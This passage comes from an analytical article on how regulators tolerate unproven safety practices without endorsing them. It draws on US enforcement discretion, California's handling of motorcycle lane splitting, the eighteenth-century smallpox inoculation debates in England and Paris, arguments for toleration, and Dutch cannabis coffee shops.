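# Regulatory toleration of unproven safety practices without official endorsement

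## What it means to tolerate a practice without endorsing it

Regulators often encounter safety practices that nobody has shown to work. They can ban or approve such a practice, but frequently they do neither. They let people continue and decline to say whether the practice works. This happens in medicine, road traffic, software and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In all of these fields, people may mistake the regulator's inaction for approval.

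An *unvalidated safety practice* is one that people adopt to reduce a danger but whose net effect on that danger nobody has established with adequate evidence. A merely hazardous product, such as fireworks, is different. People want fireworks for reasons unrelated to safety, so a regulator weighs a known danger against a pleasure. Everyone agrees that fireworks raise the chance of injury, and the argument is about how large an increase to allow. With an unvalidated safety practice, the hoped-for benefit and the possible harm are both changes in the chance of injury, and nobody knows whether the practice raises or lowers it overall. The regulator therefore cannot yet tell whether banning the practice or leaving it alone would lead to more injuries.

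*Toleration*, in the regulatory sense, is an authority's decision not to stop a practice that it knows about and has the power to stop, made without judging that the practice works. *Endorsement* is an official statement or act that vouches for a practice, such as approval, certification or recommendation. *Legitimation* occurs when an authority's conduct leads others to treat a practice as approved, whether or not the authority intended it. An agency can choose whether to endorse a practice but has much less control over whether it legitimates one.

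### Six positions an authority can take

The positions below are ordered from most hostile to most favourable. The entries on lawsuits describe the general pattern in American law, which varies by state and field.

| Position | The user's legal risk | Private lawsuits | What the public can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Fines, loss of a licence, prosecution | The breach helps the injured party; in many states breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself | Officials think the practice harmful, or the evidence too thin |
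| Stay silent | Unclear; a general duty of care may still apply | Ordinary negligence rules, with no official view to guide the court | Very little: officials may not know, may not mind or may lack staff |
| Tolerate openly | Low while the policy lasts | Largely unchanged; any legal requirement still stands and a plaintiff can point to it | Officials know and have chosen not to act; their opinion of the practice stays open |
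| Permit on conditions | None inside the conditions, penalties outside them | Keeping to the conditions is evidence of care, though seldom a full defence | Officials find the practice acceptable within limits |
| Endorse | None for the practice itself | The user has a strong argument; in some fields approval bars certain suits | Officials believe that it works |
| Require | The risk moves to people who refuse | Non-users become the easier target | Officials are sure enough to overrule dissenters |

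Silence and open toleration can have almost the same legal effect. An agency's promise of restraint binds at most the agency, so anyone who uses the practice is still subject to the same statute and could still be sued by the same people. But open toleration affects public opinion differently. Once officials announce that they know about a practice and will leave it alone, many people will read more approval into the announcement than it contains.

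### The philosophers' definition

Philosophers use "toleration" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. On the account that Rainer Forst and others use, a person tolerates something only if he objects to it, has a reason to accept it anyway, and sets a limit beyond which he will stop accepting it. For example, a Catholic prince tolerates Protestants if he thinks their worship is sinful and allows it to keep the peace, but would still put down a revolt. If he didn't object to their worship, he would be indifferent to it rather than tolerating it.

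A regulator facing an unvalidated practice usually has a reason to tolerate it and a limit to that toleration. It may fear that a ban would lead to deaths, and it will step in if people start getting hurt. But its objection is weaker than that of a prince who tolerates worship he believes is wrong, because the regulator often believes only that nobody has done the study. New data can remove the regulator's objection or turn it into a real one, while no experiment could settle the prince's.

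A regulator's toleration is also harder to recognize. Nobody mistakes the prince's forbearance for agreement, because everyone knows he disapproves of Protestants. But a regulator whose only objection is missing evidence can easily seem to have no objection. If it wants the public to know of its doubt, it has to state that doubt, and the statement has to reach the public.

### The legal instruments

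Officials can decline to enforce the law in several ways, and the terms for them overlap. In *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*, Nielson (2018), drawing on his study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned that agencies do not define even "waiver" and "exemption" uniformly, and he set his own definitions. In his usage, a waiver excuses private parties from a legal duty under express authority from Congress, while an exemption excuses them without specific authority from Congress. Prosecutorial discretion is an agency's choice not to pursue violations that have already happened.

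*Enforcement discretion* is similar to that last power, but the agency announces in advance that it will not enforce a requirement in defined circumstances, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did for some faecal transplants in 2013. The requirement stays in force for everyone, and the agency can resume enforcing it. A *no-action letter* gives one firm the same assurance about one described product or course of conduct. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued one such letter when Nielson wrote, and its letters do not bind the agency.

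Waivers and exemptions go further because they lift the duty itself, though only for those who receive them. A *regulatory sandbox* lifts or relaxes duties for selected firms, for a limited time and under supervision. The same consumer bureau has a programme roughly like this, which lets a company test an otherwise unlawful customer disclosure if it proposes a way to check whether the new version is better. As of Nielson's article, no company had used it. Lawmakers can also "grandfather" existing practices, so that a new rule binds newcomers while established users carry on as before, often with no end date.

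An unvalidated practice will struggle to pass the test that safety agencies commonly attach to waivers. A mine that wants relief from a federal safety standard must argue either that its alternative is at least as safe or that the standard would make the mine more dangerous. Nielson gives the example of the rule that keeps coal mining out of a zone 300 feet across around oil and gas wells; a mine that wants to dig closer must show that its plan is as safe as following the rule. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, likewise asks whether relief would probably achieve an equal or greater level of safety. An agency that grants relief on those terms has judged that the alternative works, which is close to endorsement. If a practice lacks the evidence, an agency can tolerate it mainly by using enforcement discretion or saying nothing.

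### How agencies decide, and why courts seldom review it

Nine federal agencies answered Nielson's survey, and he interviewed officials at four of them. Their approval rates vary widely. The mine safety agency granted around 36% of waiver requests (applicants withdrew many of the others), while the trucking agency granted nearly all. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved roughly three quarters of its 400 to 500 ordinary exemption requests a year, but only about a quarter of the more than 16,000 it had received for drones since August 2016. Agencies rarely grant waivers or exemptions without a request.

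The agencies were much less forthcoming about prosecutorial discretion, and four of the nine left that part of the survey blank. The trucking agency was the most candid. It carried out almost 8,000 investigations in the 2016 fiscal year, found violations in nearly all of them and issued about 4,400 formal claims, so more than 3,000 investigations ended without one. Older evidence from environmental law is similar. Rechtschaffen (2004), in *Promoting Pragmatic Risk Regulation*, cites a 1990 Environmental Protection Agency study of about 5,700 enforcement actions on hazardous waste, some 70% of which were informal, such as warning letters. If agencies routinely let this much pass, an outsider can infer almost nothing from a single instance of inaction about what officials think of the conduct. This supports the view that toleration need not amount to endorsement, at least where officials make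 no announcement.

Courts mostly decline to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row tried to make the FDA act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. It reasoned that the agency is better placed to weigh staff, money and chances of success, that an agency generally coerces no one by doing nothing, and that the choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

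The presumption against judicial review has limits. Congress can write guidelines that bind the agency's discretion, and courts are more willing to review a general policy of non-enforcement, or an exemption that authorises conduct in advance, than a decision about one past violation. A challenger must still show standing to sue. Nielson reports that FAA officials could recall only one lawsuit over an exemption decision, and it ended without a ruling.

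Officials have a perverse incentive to grant leniency quietly and case by case, because that kind is the hardest to challenge, while a published policy that tells everyone what to expect is the easiest. Nielson would prefer agencies to treat many similar successful requests as a sign that the rule itself needs review.

### Lane splitting in California

Lane splitting means riding a motorcycle between rows of stopped or moving vehicles. Riders do it to save time, so it is only partly a safety practice, but many also say it protects them from being hit from behind in a queue. California has taken several of the six positions on it within a few years.

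California law initially required drivers to keep as nearly as practical within one lane but did not mention lane splitting. Legislative staff described the practice as "neither expressly authorized nor prohibited" in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2016). Officials had commented on the practice, but they did not agree. The Department of Motor Vehicles' motorcycle handbook had warned since the 1980s that "Lane sharing is not safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lane-splitting*.

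In early 2013 the California Highway Patrol began to tolerate lane splitting openly by publishing guidelines for it. Insurance Journal covered them that February in *CHP Posts Rules for Motorcycle Lane-Splitting* (2013), already calling them rules in the headline. The Patrol advised riders to go no more than 10 mph faster than the traffic around them and not to split lanes where traffic was moving at 30 mph or more. The text, which survives as the California Highway Patrol's *CHP lane splitting guidelines California* (2024), includes a disclaimer that the guidelines "are not guaranteed to keep you safe".

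Many drivers seem to have remained unaware that California tolerated lane splitting, even after the guidelines came out. *The Truth About Lane-Splitting* (Roderick, 2013) noted that a state survey conducted before the guidelines had found nearly half of drivers unaware of this. In a 2014 University of California, Berkeley, survey of 951 drivers, 36% wrongly believed that lane splitting on multi-lane roads was illegal and another 12% were unsure. The two surveys may have asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that publishing the guidelines had changed what many drivers believed.

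Other people read too much into the guidelines. A Patrol officer told ABC7 that members of the public had been asking whether they were now law. In autumn 2013 Kenneth Mandler, a Sacramento man, petitioned the state's Office of Administrative Law, which hears complaints that an agency has made an "underground regulation", a rule adopted without the required public process. The procedure covers rules that an agency has "issued, used, enforced, or attempted to enforce" (California Office of Administrative Law, 2022). The Patrol's commissioner responded by certifying that his agency would not issue, use or enforce the guidelines. The Office then took the view that keeping them on a website counted as issuing them, and by July 2014 they were gone.

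Accounts of this episode conflict. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2016) reports that the Office said the Patrol had no authority to publish guidelines. But in an email quoted in Powersports Business' *AMA calls for return of lane-splitting guidelines in California*, the Office's director denied having ruled at all. She explained that once the Patrol had promised not to issue the guidelines, the law barred her office from deciding the petition. Her account is the better one to follow because it is first-hand. Nobody ever found the guidelines unlawful, but the Patrol stopped all its education work on lane splitting. Riders went on splitting lanes as legally as before.

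The legislature then tried permission on conditions. In May 2015 the Assembly voted 58–14 for a bill, AB 51, that expressly allowed lane splitting at up to 50 mph and no more than 15 mph faster than traffic. Those figures match the thresholds in a study that came out the same week, Rice, Troszak and Erhardt (2015), in *Motorcycle Lane-splitting and Safety in California*. The Berkeley team used police records of 5,969 motorcyclists who had crashed between June 2012 and August 2013, of whom 997 (17%) were splitting lanes at the time. The splitters came off better:

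| Outcome of the crash | Lane splitting | Not lane splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury | 9% | 17% |
| Torso injury | 19% | 29% |
| Arm or leg injury | 60% | 66% |
| Death | 1.2% | 3.0% |

We cannot conclude from these numbers that lane splitting made anyone safer, because the two groups differed before they crashed. Splitters wore full-face helmets more often (81% against 67%), had been drinking less often (1.2% against 3.4%), mostly rode on weekdays and were travelling more slowly.

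A more serious limitation is that every rider in the data had crashed. Rice and colleagues had no record of how many miles anyone rode, with or without lane splitting, and they say their data cannot be used to compare the risk of crashing. Deaths per mile equal crashes per mile multiplied by the share of crashes that are fatal. That share was 1.2% for riders who were lane splitting and 3.0% for those who were not, so lane splitting would kill more riders per mile if it multiplied the crash rate by more than 2.5. The study cannot show whether it does, and the 1.2% is based on just 12 deaths.

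The evidence on how to split lanes is better. With age, sex and helmet type held constant, lane-splitting riders going 15 to 25 mph faster than traffic were about twice as likely to injure their heads as the slowest group, and those going more than 25 mph faster were 2.7 times as likely. The study therefore gives the Patrol some grounds for advising riders to slow down, but not for saying that the practice is safe.

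Motorcyclists' groups disliked the conditional bill, and the American Motorcyclist Association opposed it as a restriction on something its members already did freely. Although conditional permission ranks above open toleration on the scale, it would have given these riders less freedom. In June 2016 the bill's author removed the speed limits and the express permission, and the Senate's list of supporters that month included the Association. The Senate passed the new version 38–0, the Assembly agreed 74–0, and the governor signed it on 19 August 2016.

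The final text of the California Legislature's *AB 51* (2016) defines lane splitting and allows the California Highway Patrol to write "educational guidelines" about it, but does not declare that riders may do it. Roadracing World's *California Becomes First State To Legally Recognize Lane Splitting By Motorcycles* nevertheless reported that the law had taken the practice out of its legal grey area. According to KQED's *10 things you need to know to understand lane splitting in california*, the Patrol believes the statute did not change state law, and the wording supports that view. Officers can still ticket riders who split lanes irresponsibly.

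The state again openly tolerates the practice, now with a statute behind its advice. In its current tips, published in *California Motorcyclist Safety*, the California Highway Patrol warns that danger rises with speed and with the difference in speed between the motorcycle and the traffic. It repeats that following the tips does not guarantee safety and that riders make the decision and are responsible for it.

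## How eighteenth-century authorities handled smallpox inoculation

Officials faced the same problem with smallpox inoculation as with lane splitting, but the stakes were far higher and the figures were better. In eighteenth-century Europe, smallpox killed roughly one in seven people who caught it and scarred or blinded many others. To inoculate someone, a surgeon took matter from a smallpox patient's sores and put it into a cut in a healthy person's skin. About a week later that person came down with smallpox, usually a mild case, and was normally immune afterwards. Vaccination, which Edward Jenner introduced in the 1790s, used the much milder cowpox instead.

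Inoculation killed some patients, a few of whom would otherwise never have caught smallpox. It also gave every patient a real case of the disease, which other people could catch in its full form. Patients or their parents chose to risk inoculation, but their neighbours had no say in whether they were exposed. An authority could therefore let patients take their own risk and still act to protect the neighbours.

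### The first comparative figures

England had no law on inoculation when the practice arrived in 1721. According to La Condamine, in *Lettres sur l'état présent de l'inoculation en France*, London doctors tried it on six criminals and then on five children, and the Princess of Wales chose it for her own family. La Condamine, a mathematician and traveller who wrote these letters in 1763 and 1764, led the French campaign for inoculation, so he is well informed but partisan. In Boston, the physician Zabdiel Boylston began inoculating during an epidemic in 1721. Town officials told him to stop, but he carried on.

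People were using inoculation before anyone had shown that it saved lives, so others could count the results. Spadafora, in *Mortality data, risk probability, and the psychology of assent*, describes how James Jurin, a physician and secretary of the Royal Society, collected the English figures. Jurin asked everyone who inoculated to record each patient's name, age, address, symptoms and outcome, and to send him the results in late winter so that he could publish them in spring. Doctors, gentry and clergy also sent him their observations. Later the London Smallpox Hospital, which opened in 1746, published its own record. Bennett (2020), in *Fire with Fire*, gives the hospital's figures for 1755, and La Condamine gives figures for a longer period.

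| Record | Deaths after inoculation | Deaths from natural smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Boylston, Boston, 1721–22 | about 6 of 240 (1 in 40) | over 800 of nearly 6,000 (1 in 7) |
| Jurin, running total to 1726 | 14 of 724 (1 in 52) | 2,957 of 18,089 (1 in 6) |
| London Smallpox Hospital, 1755 report | 1 of 593 | about 1 in 7 |
| London Smallpox Hospital, first 16½ years | 10 of 3,434 (1 in 343) | more than a quarter of nearly 6,500 |

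One death in 593 is a very low rate, but a second death would have doubled it, so the longer count is more reliable. Inoculation still comes out far ahead in every row.

### What the comparisons left out

Isaac Massey, apothecary to Christ's Hospital school in London, objected in 1723 that Jurin was comparing different kinds of people. Inoculators turned away the sick, and the poor could rarely afford them, whereas those who caught smallpox naturally included paupers with little or no care. Massey wanted the two groups to be as alike as possible. He reckoned that natural smallpox would then kill only about one patient in 42, leaving inoculation almost no advantage at Jurin's figure of one death in 52.

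Massey's own figures were biased too. He later supported them with a death rate of about one in 40 among patients aged 5 to 18 from the school and his private practice, but children of that age survived smallpox better than infants did. Still, the hospital's records suggest that his general point was sound. More than a quarter of its patients who caught smallpox naturally died, nearly twice the usual rate, so the choice of patients clearly made a large difference.

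Advocates also often assumed that everyone who refused inoculation would catch smallpox. In 1733 David Hartley, a physician in Bury St Edmunds, imagined a town with 3,000 people who had never had the disease. According to Spadafora, Hartley calculated that inoculation would kill 60 of them and natural smallpox 500, so inoculating everyone would save 440 lives. That figure is right only if all 3,000 would otherwise have caught the disease. Other errors made inoculation look more dangerous than it was. La Condamine pointed out that during an epidemic some patients had already caught smallpox naturally when the surgeon inoculated them, and people blamed the surgeon for their deaths.

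The most serious omission from all the tables was deaths among neighbours who caught smallpox from inoculated patients. Natural smallpox killed one patient in seven, while inoculation, on the hospital's longer record, killed one in 343. So if one inoculated patient in 49 infected a single neighbour who would otherwise have escaped the disease, inoculation would kill as many neighbours as patients.

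Practitioners knew that inoculation could spread smallpox. In Salisbury in 1752, medical men inoculated 133 residents and almost 300 people from the surrounding district. When the epidemic began to fade, all but one of the medical men agreed to stop because inoculation could restart it. In 1766 Daniel Sutton, who ran a large inoculation business in Essex, successfully defended himself in court against a charge of causing an outbreak in Chelmsford.

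Nobody could measure how much infection inoculation spread. In 1763 a Lyon doctor named Rast compared London's smallpox deaths in the 38 years before 1721 with those in the 38 years after, found more in the later period and blamed inoculation. The Chevalier de Chastellux, one of the first French nobles to be inoculated, replied that the same reasoning would blame James I for the rise in London's annual deaths after he succeeded Elizabeth. He also showed that deaths had varied widely before inoculation reached London and had peaked in the nine years before it did. These points defeated Rast's argument but did not show that inoculation was harmless to others. Bennett reports that London's smallpox deaths rose again from the 1760s, in number and as a share of all deaths, and that some contemporaries blamed inoculation.

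England's national government took no position on inoculation and left local people to manage the risk of infection. Many towns opposed inoculators who set up inside them, and Oxford threatened legal action against anyone who harboured a smallpox patient. Villages could instead hold a "general inoculation", in which everyone at risk went through the disease together, leaving few people to infect. The parish of Wotton-under-Edge in Gloucestershire went well beyond toleration in 1756, when 15 of its 17 vestrymen voted to pay a surgeon five shillings a head to inoculate the poor. He treated 336 people, of whom two died. A ratepayer sued over this use of parish money and lost.

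### Bernoulli's model and d'Alembert's reply

Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, tried to improve on calculations like Hartley's. In work he presented to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1760, he assumed that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who have not had it, and that it kills one in eight of those it infects, whatever their age. He first needed to know how many people of each age had not yet had it.

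Let P(x) be the number of people from one generation who are alive at age x, and s(x) the number of those who have never had smallpox. Each year the second group loses an eighth of its members to infection, plus its share of deaths from other causes. Bernoulli looked at the ratio of P to s. Other causes of death shrink both groups at the same rate, so they cancel out of the ratio and leave an equation that he could solve:

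s(x) = 8 P(x) / (1 + 7e^(x/8))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. By this formula, about 40% of eight-year-olds have not yet caught smallpox, compared with 15% of 16-year-olds and under 6% of 24-year-olds.

Smallpox then kills one sixty-fourth of s(x) each year (an eighth of an eighth). When Bernoulli removed those deaths from a life table, life expectancy at birth rose from about 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months, a gain of just over three years. Spadafora reports that Bernoulli gave the average gain as only two years in an introduction he added later.

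Bernoulli concluded that a prince should favour inoculation even if it killed one patient in nine. This follows from his use of averages. If inoculation killed a ninth of newborns and fully protected the rest, the generation would lose about as many years of life as it would have lost to smallpox.

Jean d'Alembert, a mathematician and co-editor of the *Encyclopédie*, replied that averages were the wrong guide for a person making the choice. The danger from inoculation is immediate, while the larger danger from smallpox is spread over a lifetime. Under Bernoulli's assumptions, a child who has not had smallpox has a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it in the coming year, or about 1 in 770 in the coming month. At the hospital's longer-run rate, inoculation concentrates more than two months of that risk into a few weeks, and at Jurin's rate, about fifteen months of it. A parent might reasonably decline,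 especially since the benefit is a few extra years of life that mostly come decades later.

D'Alembert also doubted Bernoulli's inputs. He said it was contrary to all experience that smallpox should be equally deadly at every age, and nobody had good records of the ages at which it killed, a gap Bernoulli regretted. D'Alembert also did not accept that the state's interest was the same as the citizen's. A state might gladly sacrifice one person in five if the other four would then live in good health to 100, but no individual had to see it that way. Diderot, his fellow editor, called him "a fine geometer but a very bad citizen" for this.

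D'Alembert did not oppose inoculation. He told Voltaire he had shown only that its supporters had reasoned badly, not that the practice was bad. If two fathers can reasonably weigh the same odds differently, an official has a poor case for banning inoculation or requiring it. But that argument covers only the patient's own risk. Bernoulli's model could not account for the risk to neighbours, because it fixed the yearly chance of infection at one in eight however many people chose inoculation.

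### Paris from royal silence to a ban

French officials sent mixed signals about inoculation in the 1750s. In 1755 Ambrose Hosty, a doctor in the Paris medical faculty, went to London with ministers' support to study the practice and returned in favour of it. That July the royal censor approved an attack on inoculation by another member of the faculty, adding that it could not be published soon enough.

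The next spring the Duke of Orléans decided to inoculate his son and daughter, and asked his cousin Louis XV for permission. The king would neither approve nor prohibit the plan. Théodore Tronchin, a Genevan doctor with long experience, inoculated the eight-year-old son on 25 March 1756. When the family next appeared at the Opera, the audience cheered, and Bennett describes fashionable women wearing bonnets with red-spotted ribbons to imitate the disease.

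The Duke's example explains this enthusiasm better than the king's silence does. But the Crown soon gave up its neutrality. It gave Angelo Gatti the title of consulting physician to the king. Gatti was an Italian professor who had arrived around 1760 and become the most sought-after inoculator in Paris.

Smallpox broke out in Paris in autumn 1762 and lasted through the winter, and many people blamed inoculation. In June 1763 the Parlement of Paris, a high court, provisionally banned the practice. It also ordered the faculties of medicine and theology to advise whether to permit, forbid or tolerate it, so the judges evidently saw toleration as different from permission.

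The court banned inoculation only in towns and their suburbs, where it was most likely to infect others. People could still be inoculated in the countryside, and Gatti continued to practise there, with the Duchess of Choiseul among his patients. La Condamine objected that the rule would exclude ordinary people, who had no country house to recover in.

He also thought the court had acted on rumour. By his account, Paris never had more than six or seven inoculated patients at any one time, while over 10,000 people there caught natural smallpox every year. He admitted that two patients had gone out in public after the operation but before their first symptoms, one to the Tuileries gardens and the other reportedly to the opera, but argued that they could not yet infect anyone. If his numbers are right, inoculation can have added little to the epidemic. But the hospitals would not release their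 lists of patients and deaths, which might have shown whether the epidemic was unusual.

Critics in London had made the same accusation forty years earlier. Jurin answered it by showing that deaths in 1723 peaked in January and February, while inoculation did not begin that year until 27 March. No one in Paris was collecting such figures.

The opponents still had good reasons for caution. Anton de Haen of Vienna, one of the best known, had asked in 1757 whether inoculation would save more lives than leaving smallpox to nature, whether everyone was bound to catch the disease, and whether the protection lasted for life. Nobody could fully answer any of these questions, and reports persisted of inoculated people catching smallpox again. Critics also feared that inoculation might transmit other diseases such as syphilis. Bennett argues that few physicians wanted to stop well-off parents from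 inoculating their children at little risk. They worried about what would happen if the urban poor took it up in crowded buildings. Above all, they did not want to vouch publicly for the safety of a practice that some of them seriously doubted.

### The votes of 1764

The theologians would not give an opinion until the doctors had given theirs. The medical faculty appointed a committee of twelve, which sent questionnaires to physicians across Europe. The faculty needed this help. La Condamine reckoned that perhaps six of its roughly 140 doctors had ever managed an inoculation. Many who replied had little experience of inoculation but gathered their colleagues' views, and Alexander Monro reported more than 5,500 inoculations in Scotland. Most answers were cautiously favourable. The faculty also invited all its members to submit written opinions, but a year later nobody had done so.

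The committee split six to six in early 1764, and each half wrote its own report. According to La Condamine, a leading opponent of inoculation tried to break the tie by asking for the view of the faculty's dean, an old friend who had no vote. When the dean supported inoculation, the opponent objected that the dean could not vote, and the committee agreed to leave him out. La Condamine was not in the room and plainly enjoyed the story, so some details may be embellished.

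Guillaume-Joseph de L'Épine read the opponents' report to the faculty on 29 August 1764. He said the evidence on either side was not decisive enough for an irrevocable ruling, but concluded that the faculty should reject inoculation outright as harmful. Antoine Petit read the supporters' report on 5 September. He listed the benefits and answered the objections, then asked only that the authorities tolerate inoculation outside the large cities until new trials proved it as useful in France as it was elsewhere.

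De L'Épine and Petit both conceded that something remained to be proved about inoculation. De L'Épine would have stopped the practice until its supporters made their case, while Petit would have let it continue in the meantime. Petit's proposal was very modest, since the court's ban did not cover the countryside and the rules would have changed mainly in smaller towns. As La Condamine summarises it, the proposal also assigned nobody to run the new trials.

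About 90 doctors attended on 5 September. One of the fiercest opponents, expecting to win, insisted on an immediate vote. The faculty voted 52 to 26 for toleration, and another 13 refused to vote until they knew more. One of the six committee members who had backed de L'Épine switched sides.

But under the faculty's rules, a decree had to pass votes at three separate meetings. At the second, a stormy session on 11 September, de L'Épine complained of haste and asked his colleagues to annul the first vote. They declined but agreed to hear the notes to his report and to let Petit and others dispute them. Four days later, La Condamine wrote that nobody had yet set a date for the next meeting.

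### What toleration meant to its supporters

Petit's restraint at first baffled La Condamine, who wrote that the authorities should not even tolerate inoculation if it was bad, and should authorise, encourage and protect it if it was good. He suspected that Petit's side had asked for so little because they feared they could get nothing more. Le Hoc, a doctor writing against inoculation as "Candide", had already said that the authorities should neither permit it nor tolerate it.

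But later in the same letter La Condamine defended toleration as a separate decision from endorsement. To tolerate inoculation, he argued, the faculty needed to see only that it was not pernicious and might be useful. The faculty had still to examine whether it was good enough to recommend. He compared the two votes to French lawsuits, in which judges settled a simple case as soon as they had heard the advocates but sent a complicated one away for someone to study the documents. He thought the doctors had heard enough to decide on toleration, and saw no contradiction in their voting for it and then asking for more evidence before deciding on endorsement.

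La Condamine also appealed to liberty. The law let tightrope walkers and acrobats risk their necks to earn a little more than a safer trade would pay. He thought it would be tyrannical to stop someone from taking a much smaller risk to save his own life. This is a good argument about the patient, but it doesn't address the risk to neighbours, who could catch smallpox from him. La Condamine accepted that the faculty still had to work out what precautions public safety required.

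Other doctors used the word "tolerance" in the same limited way. Théophile de Bordeu, another Paris physician, published a history of medicine in 1764 whose title said that its findings seemed favourable to the "tolerance" of inoculation, but did not claim that inoculation worked.

La Condamine also feared that a hasty ban on inoculation would embarrass everyone, as the ban on antimony had. Some doctors gave this poisonous mineral as a medicine, but in 1566 the faculty condemned it and the Parlement banned it. The faculty expelled a member in 1609 for using it, then added it to its own list of useful drugs in 1637. The faculty and the Parlement did not revoke their rulings until 1666, so for 29 years the law prohibited a remedy that the faculty recognised.

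### How the dispute ended

Historians differ about when the Paris medical faculty decided. Spadafora says that it chose "quasi-toleration" in 1768. Bennett dates the two-to-one vote to 1764 but says the deadlock never formally ended. Hasebe (2025) writes in *La querelle de l'inoculation à la faculté de médecine de Paris (1763-1774)* that the deliberations dragged on until 1768, when the king authorised inoculation at the École Militaire, the royal military school.

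The accounts are mostly consistent if we distinguish a vote from a binding decree. The faculty voted for toleration on 5 September 1764, but this was only the first of three required votes. Whatever the faculty concluded in 1768, the Crown acted that year without waiting for a full endorsement. By then officials had stopped strictly enforcing the ban, and they later lifted it.

Inoculation had also become safer during the debate in Paris. English practitioners had found that a light scratch and fresh air gave better results than deep cuts and purges. Daniel Sutton's family reportedly recorded 55,000 inoculations between 1760 and 1767 with six deaths, or about one in 9,000. The family kept these records for its own business, so the true death rate may well have been higher, but even ten times the recorded rate would have been far below Jurin's.

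Louis XV, who had declined to give an opinion in 1756, died of smallpox in 1774. Doctors inoculated his successor, Louis XVI, the same year, and Hasebe dates the end of the quarrel to that operation.

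## The case for tolerating unproven practices

The Paris doctors who voted to tolerate inoculation in 1764 could have done so without believing that it worked. They might have thought that rich families would inoculate their children regardless of the vote, or that nobody had proved the practice harmful. Defenders of toleration still use both arguments and at least three others. The arguments depend on different facts, so one can hold for a practice even if the rest fail.

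### The practice will go on anyway

Many people ignore a ban on something they badly want to do. The ban then drives them to do it out of sight, away from clean equipment and anyone who could call an ambulance, and officials stop hearing about injuries. In *Two More Alberta Safe Consumption Sites Will Close. Advocates Fear the Worst*, Hennig (2026) interviewed Brandon Shaw, who had been a patient at an Edmonton hospital before and after it opened a supervised room for drug use. Shaw said that before the room opened, patients injected in bathrooms and hallways, where they could easily die because nobody found them.

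Suppose 1,000 people would continue a practice despite a ban, and 20 of them (2%) would be seriously injured each year. If practising openly halves the risk to 1%, toleration leads to fewer injuries as long as the total number of users stays below 2,000. Above 2,000 it leads to more, assuming the new users would otherwise have run no such risk. The argument therefore fails if toleration attracts too many new users, or if the practice is no safer in the open. It is also weak when a practice depends on a few large suppliers, because officials can shut them down and most users will have to stop.

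### A ban needs evidence too

When nobody knows whether a safety practice works, banning it is a guess, just as allowing it is, even though a ban can look cautious. Wansley points out in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* that the rule "ban it until someone proves it safe" gives no clear answer when a technology creates some risks and reduces others, and an unvalidated safety practice may do both.

This argument holds only when a practice seems about as likely to work as to fail, and often that isn't the case. If nine out of ten similar remedies have turned out useless or harmful, officials have good reason to expect the same of the tenth. They may also fear one mistake more than the other, for instance if the possible harm is permanent and the benefit is small.

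Wansley accepts that regulators lack evidence, but he would let them impose a temporary moratorium and run experiments rather than tolerate the product in the meantime. He argues that while an agency waits for better information, firms organise and the public gets used to the product, until the agency can no longer impose even a restriction that the evidence supports. Lack of evidence alone therefore doesn't settle the choice between a ban and toleration, and officials also need to consider which decision they could still reverse in five years.

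### Early endorsement can fix a poor method in place

A regulator may have reason not to approve a practice it finds promising. Once a method is approved, schools teach it and courts judge other methods against it, so anyone who tries something better takes a legal risk. If a government had certified inoculation in the 1720s, it would have certified the deep cuts then in use, and practitioners would have been less free to try the light scratch that later proved better.

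The legal scholars Sidney Shapiro and Robert Glicksman defend a broader version of this idea, which Rechtschaffen examines. They argue that regulators have too little time and knowledge to get their first decision right and should therefore adjust rules afterwards as experience accumulates, including through enforcement discretion. Shapiro and Glicksman admit that this flexibility can weaken protections, invite favouritism and shut the public out. To address this, they would require agencies to follow published criteria and explain each adjustment in writing.

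The argument holds only while practitioners are still improving the method. It also counts against tolerating a practice only when people follow a written list of conditions, because the list can become as rigid as an approved standard.

### Use teaches what a laboratory cannot

Some effects of a practice appear only when ordinary people use it in ordinary conditions. A hospital trial could show that nurses can reverse an overdose, but not whether people who inject drugs would walk several blocks and wait for a seat so that a nurse could watch them inject.

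But people learn very little from using a practice unless someone records the results and has a sound comparison. Even with Jurin's inoculation tables, Massey could still object that the comparison was unfair. Without records and a comparison, a practice can go on for decades while both sides keep their original opinions. Officials also have to be willing to act on what they learn.

### People may accept risks to themselves

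La Condamine compared inoculation to tightrope walking, and John Stuart Mill argued more generally in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. On this view, the state should not stop someone from taking an unproven precaution, even a foolish one, if he bears the consequences.

The person must understand the risk he is taking, though, and nobody can tell him the odds when a practice is unvalidated. He can still consent if he knows that the odds are unknown. This gives officials who rely on the argument a reason to state their doubts publicly. The argument weakens as more of the risk falls on other people, and it does not apply to children. Its application to people with an addiction is disputed because critics doubt that they choose freely.

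### Dutch coffee shops

The Dutch word *gedogen* means knowingly leaving an illegal activity alone, and since the 1970s the best-known example has been the sale of cannabis in "coffee shops". Cannabis is a hazardous product that people buy for pleasure, and the safety practice is selling it in these shops. Dutch policymakers hoped that people who could buy cannabis over a counter would stay away from dealers who also sold heroin.

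Selling cannabis remains a crime, but prosecutors leave a shop alone if it meets national criteria:

- It does not advertise.
- It does not sell hard drugs.
- It does not cause a nuisance.
- It does not admit or serve anyone under 18.
- It sells no more than 5 grams per customer per day and keeps no more than 500 grams in stock.
- It serves only residents of the Netherlands, a rule that many municipalities do not enforce.

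These criteria cover a shop's sales but not its supply. Growing cannabis and buying it for the shop both remain illegal (EenVandaag, *Neemt hierdoor de criminaliteit af?*, 2026). A shop that sells 5 grams to each of 100 customers has used up its permitted stock and must commit an offence to restock. According to RAND's *Evaluating the controlled cannabis supply chain experiment in the Netherlands*, this arrangement limits oversight of the product's quality and origin and leaves production open to criminals.

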